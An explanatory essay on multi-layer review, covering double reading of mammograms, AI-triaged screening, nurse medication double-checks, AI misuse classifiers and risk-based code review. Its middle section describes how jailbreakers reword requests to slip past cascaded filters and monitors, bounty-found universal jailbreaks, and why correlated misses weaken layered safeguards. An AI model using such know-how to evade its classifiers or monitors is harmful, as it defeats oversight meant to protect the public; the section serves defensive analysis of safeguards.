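In England, adding a second reader and arbitration found 873 more cancers than the first reader alone, while the programme called back about 13,000 fewer women. Calling back every woman whom either reader flagged, without arbitration, would have meant about 69 call-backs per 1,000 women instead of 41. The readers disagreed about only 34 in every 1,000 women, so arbitration added little work to those women's 2,000 ordinary readings.

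These figures probably understate how well a single English reader would do alone. A first reader who knows that colleagues will review every flagged mammogram can flag more of them. The count of cancers also leaves out any that one reader flagged and arbitration wrongly dismissed, since those women had no biopsy at the time. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, which covers 28,636 women in a Spanish programme, found a smaller benefit. Double reading with arbitration found 148 cancers, compared with 137 for single reading, and call-backs rose slightly, from 1,322 to 1,366.

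The extra cancers are also less serious, on average, than the ones the first reader finds. In the Dutch study, 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader flagged. Some might never have harmed the woman, and finding those led to treatment she didn't need, a problem known as *overdiagnosis*.

Reading mammograms is cheap by medical standards. A Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and radiologists accounted for less than 10% of that. If the two readings cost the same, the second cost at most €3.30 per woman, or about €4,000 per additional cancer detected. These figures exclude the cost of tests on the 530 healthy women the second reader called back.

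### Separate readers still miss the same cancers

Doctors eventually diagnosed 866 cancers among the Dutch women, including 162 interval cancers and six that the programme found through another check. The first reader had missed 250 of the 866. An equally good second reader whose mistakes were independent of the first reader's would have caught 71% of those 250, but the actual second readers caught 33%.

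Part of the gap comes from interval cancers that nobody could have seen at screening. But even if half of the interval cancers were invisible then, the second readers would have caught only about half of the visible cancers that the first readers missed, compared with an expected 78%. Some cancers are hard to see, so the two readers' errors aren't independent even when the first verdict is hidden from the second reader. Knight and Leveson suggested the same pattern for programmers.

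Hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader still helps. In the English data, the second reader could see that decision for about two thirds of the women. Cooper and colleagues estimated that, at a woman's first screening, second readers agreed with a decision to call her back 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% when they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second called her back about 2.3% of the time either way.

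The first reader's decision therefore influenced the second reader only when it was an alarm. This is risky because two readers who agree on a false alarm usually bypass arbitration, so nobody else questions it. The final call-back rate was 3.96% when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 4.16% when they could, with no clear difference in cancers found. Differences between centres probably explain part of the gap in call-back rates, because first readers, who never had an earlier decision to see, also called back fewer women where the second reading was blinded.

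The effect may be larger without arbitration. In an earlier Dutch comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, sensitivity was 83% for blinded pairs and 76% for pairs in which the second reader knew the first reader's verdict, though the blinded pairs also sent more healthy women for biopsies.

### Using AI to decide who gets a second reader

Radiologists are in short supply, and most of their second readings concern healthy women. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could direct the second reader to the examinations most likely to show cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. The other group's examinations went through these steps:

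1. An AI program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, the highest score.
3. The program marked suspicious areas on the images to help the radiologists.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* says that about 90% of the examinations went to one reader. That implies about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% cut, which is close to the 44% reduction in workload the trial reported.

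The final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The figures on cancers found at screening, call-backs, false positives and workload come from earlier reports of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for everyone |
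|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back (first 80,033 women) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The main question was whether reading most examinations only once would mean missing more cancers. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed. The top of that interval corresponds to about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

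Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), but these comparisons are descriptive, and the trial was too small to show whether the differences are real.

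The increase in cancers found at screening is more certain, at 29% with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%, but its value is harder to assess. The sensitivities and interval cancer counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, not 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Detecting them may save lives if it happens a round earlier, but it does harm if the cancers would never have caused trouble. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

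This also affects the comparison of sensitivities. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The AI group's higher sensitivity reflects both more known cancers and fewer missed ones.

### What MASAI leaves open

MASAI compares double reading for everyone with a hybrid that saves double reading for the riskiest cases. Both groups included second readings, so the trial doesn't compare hybrid with single-layer review. The AI group used far less of the radiologists' time and did at least as well on interval cancers, which is a stronger result than if both groups had used the same amount of time. The workload comparison leaves out the cost of the software.

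The trial also does not isolate the effect of sorting, because only the radiologists in the AI group saw the program's marks. Sorting might have led them to miss some cancers while the marks helped them find a larger number, and the total would still look good. Separating the two effects would require another group, such as one in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the marks, or one in which the score decided the number of readers but nobody saw the marks.

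Other studies suggest that AI support can raise detection without sorting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each examination. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in call-backs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in a programme that requires two independent readers. Detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and call-backs were slightly lower with AI (37.4 compared with 38.3 per 1,000).

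PRAIM was not a randomised trial, so the examinations read with AI may have differed from the rest, but it supports MASAI's finding that radiologists detect more cancers with AI, in a much larger and more ordinary setting. It also qualifies the case for removing the second reader. The increases in detection of 14% in Korea and 18% in Germany both lie within MASAI's confidence interval, so AI support alone could explain the extra cancers detected, and sorting may only have reduced the workload.

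Replacing one of two readers with software has sometimes increased false alarms. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reviewed studies of an older generation of programs. Only one study, of 28,204 British women, met the review's standard for its main analysis. In that study, one reader with software found almost the same number of cancers as two readers (7.02 and 7.06 per 1,000 women) but called back more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

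Marks also make the radiologist less independent of the AI. Sánchez reports reader studies in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In MASAI, most examinations had no second radiologist to correct such an error. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, avoided this problem by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists while they read. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, in which the AI acted as a third independent reader and could send an examination to the consensus discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it.

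The sorting depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of Transpara on past examinations. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. The remaining cancers would have gone to one reader under MASAI's rule. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, so more than half of those would also have had only one reader.

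A low score doesn't clear a woman, though, because a radiologist still reads every examination. This is safer than tiers of AI agents in which a case that the first tier wrongly passes gets no further review.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines, such as opioids and chemotherapy, for a wrong drug, dose or route before a patient receives them. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the right dose from the original order and compares it with what the first nurse has prepared. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the drug and dose and asking for agreement.

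*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

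| Type of check, where policy required two nurses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always did the double check that the policy required, but the second check was almost never independent. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking these doses and either errors or their potential severity. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher.

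Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, the 3,332 completed checks in the table took about 355 hours.

The result was different for the other 1,577 doses, where nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those (confidence interval 5% to 46% lower). A nurse who asks for help because something seems odd may get a more careful check than one who needs a signature. But more careful nurses may also ask more often and make fewer mistakes anyway, and an observational study can't rule that out. The study also can't show how well independent checking works, because only 36 of the doses that required a second check got an independent one.

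The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking in hospitals and rated only three as good. Westbrook co-authored this review, so the two sources are not entirely separate. None of the studies measured harm to patients, and only three explained whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

Some of the studies did find benefits. In a trial that Kruse and colleagues published in 1992, covering 129,234 doses on Australian wards for older patients, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At that rate, avoiding one error takes roughly 1,160 double checks, or about 124 hours at the speed Westbrook and colleagues measured. The real time per avoided error may be much lower, because Kruse and colleagues relied on charts and voluntary incident reports. Those records must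 have missed a great many errors, since Koyama and colleagues put the usual rate of administration errors at 20% to 25% of doses. In a good-quality Finnish study by Härkänen and colleagues, in which observers watched the nurses, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check.

Douglass and colleagues planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug, in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Among pairs using a single check, 91% missed the wrong dose and 46% missed the wrong drug, compared with 67% and none among pairs using a double check. This is the most direct evidence that a second nurse can catch mistakes. However, the single-check group handled a sedative and the double-check group handled insulin, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy.

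Emergencies leave less time for double-checking. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the two nurses checked the incorrect step and missed the error.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which publishes guidelines on double-checking, still defends the practice. Its reply to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, argues for using independent checks judiciously. That position is compatible with the evidence, because a lack of good studies doesn't show that independent checks fail. There is much less support for requiring a second signature on thousands of doses when the second nurse has already heard the first nurse's answer.

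### Why the second radiologist adds more

Reading an image and checking a syringe are different jobs, and no experiment has tried the checking procedure from one in the other. But some differences in how the second check works are a plausible explanation.

A second radiologist examines the whole mammogram and, in a blinded programme, does not know the first radiologist's verdict. A nurse who has already heard a colleague's answer mostly confirms it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse finish checking the dose against the original order before looking at the first nurse's work. In a children's hospital that Alsulami and colleagues observed, nurses completed most steps of the double check at least 90% of the time but checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Working separately would help most with the calculation, because it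 is the one step where the second nurse has to produce an answer.

AI reviewers have a similar weakness. Song found that a model reviewing its work again in the same conversation did worse than one starting afresh. But two people who check independently are more likely to make the same mistake than the guidelines for nurses suggest. The Dutch radiologists worked separately and still missed many of the same cancers.

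Screening programmes also record both readers' verdicts in the computer system, and when they differ, the case goes to someone else. Two nurses checking a medicine usually have to settle a disagreement between themselves at the bedside, and Koyama and colleagues note that a junior nurse might not correct a senior one. If the junior nurse stays silent, the hospital records that both agreed, with no sign that one had doubts.

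In Cochran and colleagues' study of 12 rural American hospitals, 9 of 10 preparation and administration errors reached patients when two nurses checked, 16 of 23 when one did, and 4 of 12 when staff scanned bar codes. These numbers are far too small to rank the methods, and Koyama and colleagues rated the study as poor. But a scanner's result isn't affected by deference to a senior colleague, and it adds evidence that doesn't depend on either nurse's memory or expectations.

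The last difference is that errors in reading mammograms are easier to detect afterwards than medication errors. When a radiologist calls a woman back, further tests show whether she has cancer. If both readers clear her wrongly, the cancer may appear in the records as an interval cancer within two or three years. A programme can therefore estimate what each reader adds and change the rules if the second one adds too little. Only about 1% to 4% of medication errors harm the patient, according to Koyama and colleagues, and incident reports seriously undercount the rest. Westbrook and colleagues had to put observers on the wards to find out that a check nurses carried out thousands of times was hardly ever independent.

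## Dangerous requests: fast filters and stronger second reviewers

A company that runs an AI service has to stop people who try to misuse it, for example by asking for help with a biological weapon. It has to do this without refusing the far larger number of ordinary biology questions from students, doctors and researchers. Companies train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate filters that check the conversation and can block an answer.

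### Why rare dangers make false alarms expensive

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter with 95% recall catches 950 of them, but its false rejection rate determines how many harmless requests it also rejects.

| False rejection rate | Harmless requests refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 37,996 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 16% |

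A filter that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests would refuse about 105 of them for each dangerous one it stopped. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the two lower rates for the company's older and newer filters. Even if a filter refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests, five out of six refusals in this example are mistakes.

Having people check every alarm would not solve the problem. At a false rejection rate of 1%, they would have to read about 101,000 conversations to find the 950 dangerous ones. At two minutes each, that would take about 3,400 hours. A stronger AI filter would make fewer mistakes, but running one as large as the model it protects on every request could roughly double the computing bill.

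### How a cascade works

In a *cascade*, a fast filter screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one. The fast filter can clear a request but can't refuse it, unlike Jung and colleagues' first judge, which could settle any case it was confident about. A cascade therefore follows the "both must reject" rule, and the second stage can dismiss most of the first's false alarms.

If the first stage passes on a share r₁ of the dangerous requests, and the second catches a share r₂ of those, then

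recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂.

Every request incurs the first stage's cost, c₁, and the share e that goes further also incurs the second stage's cost, c₂, so

average cost per request = c₁ + e × c₂.

The table applies these formulas to the same 10 million requests. The strong filter costs one unit per request and the cheap one costs 0.01. The cheap filter sends 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones to the strong filter. Except in the third row, the strong filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests it checks and rejects 1% of the harmless ones.

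| Arrangement | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter on everything | 950 | 99,990 | 1.00 |
| Cascade | 855 | 5,000 | 0.06 |
| Cascade with a perfect second stage | 900 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Cascade whose first stage passes on 99% of dangerous and 10% of harmless requests | 941 | 10,000 | 0.11 |

The cascade uses far less computing and refuses far fewer harmless requests, but it misses 95 additional dangerous ones. Even a perfect second stage can catch at most 900 dangerous requests, because the other 100 never reach it. Making the first stage more sensitive improves recall more than perfecting the second, but it requires more computing and causes more refusals.

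The value of r₂ has to come from the cases the first stage sends to the second, not from the second stage's average over all dangerous requests. The cascade catches 900 dangerous requests if the strong filter's 50 misses are all among the 100 that the cheap filter lets through, and 850 if none of them are. Correlated misses therefore help here, as they did earlier for two reviewers who both had to reject. False alarms are probably correlated too, because both filters are more likely to flag harmless questions that look suspicious, so a real cascade may refuse more than 5,000.

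### Anthropic's move from one stage to two

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of testing but refused too many harmless requests, and an updated version that refused fewer. That design used one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. It wasn't a cascade, because neither filter passed cases to the other.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared their own implementation of this design with three newer ones. The first was a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the output together with the input. The other two were cascades, and the exchange classifier is the best single-stage baseline for them.

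| | Input and output filters | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Production cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Test attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 5.1 |

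The two-stage cascade cost less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier, and testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate. But the researchers also switched to a newer model and ran it more efficiently. They report that the updated second-stage classifier alone cut costs threefold, so the cascade accounts for a further factor of about 1.8. The first stage cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so most of the money still went to screening harmless conversations.

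The production cascade replaced that first stage with a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe uses almost no compute and passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. By the cost formula, average compute is then little more than 5.5% of what running the second stage on everything would use. Total compute fell by a further factor of eight. Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1% of what running the model uses, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

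When the probe passes a case on, the system bases its verdict on both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the stronger classifier. In a test on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe and a classifier together did better than either alone, and better than two classifiers together. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this test using the same conversations, which may exaggerate the gain a little, although equal weights did nearly as well.

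In the researchers' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic under the older design to 0.050%. Anthropic's headline figure is a larger drop, 87%, because it starts from the 2025 system's 0.38%. The production cascade refused about 1,200 more requests in every 10 million than the single exchange classifier did. These rates come from different periods and partly from different guarded models. They also include any dangerous requests that the filters rightly refused, so the false rejection rates are slightly lower.

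### What the testers found

Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on at least six of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Four methods got answers to all eight questions past the input and output filters, and one got them past the exchange classifier. No method in the bounty programme got answers to all eight past either cascade.

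Testers took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the production cascade, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between testing the exchange classifier and testing the cascades. The evidence that the cascades are harder to defeat than a single exchange classifier is therefore weak, though there is strong evidence that they use much less compute.

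### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's system cards, which report a new model's test results and safeguards, describe a similar arrangement. According to the June 2026 card for GPT-5.6, a fast first tier decides whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model in the second tier decides what kind of threat, if any, the response poses, and blocks high-risk responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers for OpenAI's newer flagship model.

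The first tier screens for a topic, whereas Anthropic's screens for signs of harm. A topic filter has to send a biology student's homework to the second tier along with dangerous requests, which makes e larger and the system more expensive. But it may miss fewer dangerous requests, since recognising that a conversation is about biology is presumably easier than recognising that it is dangerous.

In higher-risk uses, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that read the model's internal activity, much like Anthropic's probe. When one flags a problem, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. Human review happens at the account level. If a user's requests reach a set level of risk, OpenAI may review the account more closely, sometimes manually, and can restrict or ban it.

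The GPT-5.6 card gives the monitor's recall overall, on prompts, and on the model's responses. The last column shows what overall recall would be if the monitor's misses on prompts and responses were independent.

| | Prompts | Responses | Overall | Overall if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 71.6% | 81.0% | 81.6% | 94.6% |

Overall recall is higher than recall on prompts or responses alone, so it presumably counts a conversation as caught if the monitor flags either one. If so, checking prompts as well as responses added only 0.6 points in cybersecurity. It would have added nearly 14 points if the monitor's misses on prompts and responses were independent. The comparison is rough because the figures may not all come from the same conversations.

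OpenAI doesn't break recall down by tier, but the cascade formula implies that the first tier sent at least 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases to the second. The test set mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and artificial examples. It was meant to be difficult, so recall on blunt requests may be higher. OpenAI doesn't report a false rejection rate alongside the recall figures, so it's hard to judge how good the monitor is.

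### Why misuse is different from error

A person who wants a forbidden answer can reword the request until every layer misses it. Suppose a share q(x) of dangerous requests take the form x, and two layers, either of which can block a request, miss that form with probabilities m₁(x) and m₂(x). The share that gets past both is the sum of q(x) × m₁(x) × m₂(x) over all forms. When reviewers look for ordinary errors, or radiologists look for tumours, q stays much the same whatever they do. People who want to misuse the service change q by moving to forms that both layers are likely to miss.

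For example, two filters might each miss 5% of a test set, with only 0.1% missed by both. That is better than the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent. But someone who finds a request that both filters miss can send it repeatedly, and the average miss rate doesn't measure how hard such a request is to find.

Multiplying the miss rates of different safeguards is therefore a mistake, even when each rate is accurate. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI reported that training the 2025 product's model prevented bad answers to 88% of inputs on one test set and 97% on another, while the monitor scored 84% on a third. Multiplying misses of 12% and 16% suggests that fewer than 2% of dangerous requests succeed. But the figures come from different requests, and in practice the monitor is tested only on requests that have already got past the model's training.

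Repeated attempts also give a request more chances to pass, like the extra rounds in Cho and Sun's revision loop. With 94.8% recall and independent attempts, a person has an even chance of getting at least one answer through in 13 tries. OpenAI argues that one answer isn't enough to cause severe harm, because an attacker would probably need help with many steps, and frequent refusals or a ban would get in the way. That is reasonable if the attacker has to find a new gap for each step. A *universal jailbreak*, one method that works on many requests, removes most of that obstacle, which is why both companies test for it. AI Lab Watch doubts that bans will be effective and thinks OpenAI's weakest assumption is that users can't keep getting past the safeguards.

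A filter that blocks most attacks can still fail against a determined person. Anthropic's 2025 filters cut the success rate of test attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but a participant in a public bounty programme found a universal jailbreak. In tests, experts outside the later bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the layered, two-stage cascade, though only with substantial effort.

Companies can make a shared gap harder to find by building layers that fail in different ways. For this reason, OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its filters, and Anthropic combines a probe with a separate classifier. But researchers measure the correlation between layers on attacks they already have, and a new attack aimed at both layers may not follow the same pattern.

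Fixing known attacks also helps. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the best universal jailbreak from its automated search for GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.0% with blocking off. After OpenAI added more protections, the same attack succeeded on none. But that result doesn't show how long it would take to find the next attack. AI Lab Watch raised the same problem in 2025, after OpenAI fixed weaknesses that outside testers had found in ChatGPT Agent.

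### What outside bodies have confirmed

Most of the numbers on both companies' filters come from the companies themselves. Many of Anthropic's testers were outsiders, but Anthropic set the questions and used AI models to grade the answers. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues report no separate results from them. The AI conference ICLR accepted *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so other researchers have reviewed the methods, but peer review doesn't involve repeating the tests.

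OpenAI's card for Astra includes a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. This is the closest thing to an outside measurement of both kinds of error, but OpenAI published the result, and the test covers the model's own refusals as well as the filters. SecureBio also cautioned, in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, that the answers a model does give can vary a good deal in risk.

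The card gives 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI's biological filters were off during that assessment. If the older figures come from it, some of the apparent improvement in safeguards and some of the increase in false alarms may come from switching the filters on.

Four private firms also tried to defeat Astra's safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage had blocked a request, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. That is encouraging, but OpenAI set the criteria and reported the outcome.

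Independent evidence on other filters is less favourable. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested misuse detectors on the market with harmful and harmless questions, some asked directly and some inside a jailbreak. None detected more than 80% in every category. The paper recommended using more capable models as detectors. A cascade makes this affordable by running them only on the small share of traffic that the first stage passes on.

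## Matching the amount of review to the risk

A cascade of filters saves money by running its stronger stage only on requests that look suspicious. Organisations can ration any kind of review this way, but they first have to decide which work deserves another layer and how to recognise that work when it arrives.

### When another layer pays for itself

A layer is worth adding when the harm from the errors it newly prevents exceeds its own cost plus the cost of the extra false rejections and delay. For one piece of work, that means

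q × H > c + f × F + d.

On the left, q is the probability that the new layer catches an error the earlier layers missed, and H is the harm that error would do. On the right, c is the cost of the review, f is the probability that it rejects good work the earlier layers passed, F is the cost of such a rejection, and d is the cost of the delay.

Suppose the two reviewers with correlated misses from the earlier example review 1,000 changes to a program. The second reviewer reads the 885 changes the first passed, catches 9 of the 30 remaining errors and rejects about 43 good changes. Suppose also that each reading costs $20 in an engineer's time and $5 in delay, and each false rejection costs $50 because the author has to answer it.

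| Effect of the second reviewer on 1,000 changes | Documentation fixes | Payment system changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done by one missed error | $100 | $20,000 |
| Extra errors caught | 9 | 9 |
| Harm prevented | $900 | $180,000 |
| Cost of readings and delay | $22,125 | $22,125 |
| Cost of extra false rejections | $2,150 | $2,150 |
| Net result | −$23,375 | +$155,725 |

An error in the documentation might confuse a few readers until someone corrects it, while an error in the payment system could charge thousands of customers twice. The columns differ only in the harm an error would do, and that difference changes whether a second reviewer is worth the cost. The second reviewer breaks even when a missed error costs about $2,700, or about $1,160 if the two reviewers' misses are independent. Few organisations know exactly what an error would cost them, but many could say whether it would be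 more or less than $2,700.

If the second reviewer is instead an AI that causes no delay and costs $1.50 per change, roughly the average for Copilot's Balanced tier, the total cost falls to about $3,500 and the break-even harm to about $390. False rejections then make up over 60% of the total cost, so the reviewer's precision matters more than its price when reviews are this cheap.

The cost of delay can also outweigh the benefit of a second review. If the payment system is down and losing $2,000 an hour, holding back a repair for four hours costs $8,000. The second reviewer prevents only about $200 of harm per change on average, so the company should release the repair and review it afterwards.

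### How organisations assign risk

The simplest method is a fixed rule based on the kind of change, such as requiring a person to approve anything that touches payments. Some open-source projects seem to do this informally. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of public code projects, found that in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactors (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type.

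It makes sense to give bug fixes more human review, because AI reviewers are worse at checking them. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 public code repositories, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. After adjusting for size and other differences, the odds of finding the bug were about half as high in a bug fix as in a new feature. The odds were also lower in larger changes and in those that mixed several kinds of file. A person might still catch a bug that the AI reviewer misses, so each of these traits raises q in the cost rule, even when the harm is ordinary.

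A second method is to train a model on past changes to predict which new ones will cause trouble. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large company that used to block all changes during busy periods and now manages the risk of each change instead. At Amazon Prime Video, the best model in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) identified 83% of risky changes on average. The number of lines added or deleted predicted risk poorly, and the complexity of the code predicted it much better. A rule that lets every small change through would therefore be unreliable, even though AI reviewers find bugs more easily in small changes.

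The third method relies on the reviewer's own confidence, as in the chains of AI judges that escalate cases when their confidence is low. It costs almost nothing, but the confidence needs testing against known answers, as in Cho and Sun's calibrated release rules. Even well-calibrated confidence indicates only how likely the reviewer is to be wrong, not how much harm the error would do.

### Meta's automatic approvals

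Meta uses all three methods together. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk code changes without a human reviewer. The company's engineers built it because code was arriving faster than people could read it. Changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, and the average change had doubled in size.

Most AI-written changes go through these steps:

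1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial reporting law, and sources without a good record. For one of Meta's coding agents, each set of standard instructions must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident, a failure in a live service.
2. A model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes can continue.
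3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must find no sign of risk and give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10.
4. If the change passes every step, it goes live after a delay in which a person can still reject it. If it fails any step, it goes to a human reviewer.

The default is stricter for changes written by people, and only the safest 5% are eligible. Some of these go live immediately and a person reviews them afterwards, which suits the urgent repair in the payment example.

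RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Compared with other changes, those it reviewed had one third the rate of reverts (changes engineers later undid) and one fiftieth the rate of incidents. These low rates mainly show that Meta is good at picking safe changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have about one thirteenth of the flagged group's incident rate, even if both groups received the same review.

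The paper acknowledges that Meta didn't randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or a person, which would have been a fair test. Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught them. This is reassuring, but they made that judgment in hindsight.

Meta also loosened the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let RADAR approve more changes without making them less safe. However, they report an approval rate (60%) only for the period after the threshold was loosened, and their incident and revert rates combine both periods. The results suggest that RADAR saves time, but the amount is less clear. Median review time was 35% lower than for changes reviewed by people, but the paper also claims a reduction of over 330% in the time to close a change, which is impossible because a time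 can't fall by more than 100%.

### When a dangerous case looks safe

Suppose an AI agent edits one line of a text file that lists how many decimal places each currency uses. A router that sorts changes by file type and size treats this as a documentation fix. But the payment system reads the file, and the edit gives the Japanese yen two decimal places instead of none, so customers in Japan pay 100 times too much. The company may have a panel of specialist reviewers and a payments expert for high-risk changes, but the router doesn't send them this one.

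Even a good router can miss many dangerous changes. If it has the same recall as Prime Video's model, it sends 83 of every 100 dangerous changes to full review. A full review that catches 95% of those stops about 79. Of the 21 that get through, 17 never reached full review. Halving the full review's miss rate would stop only about two more, while a cheap reviewer that caught half of the dangerous changes on the low-risk route would stop eight or nine. The MASAI trial similarly had one radiologist read even the lowest-risk mammograms.

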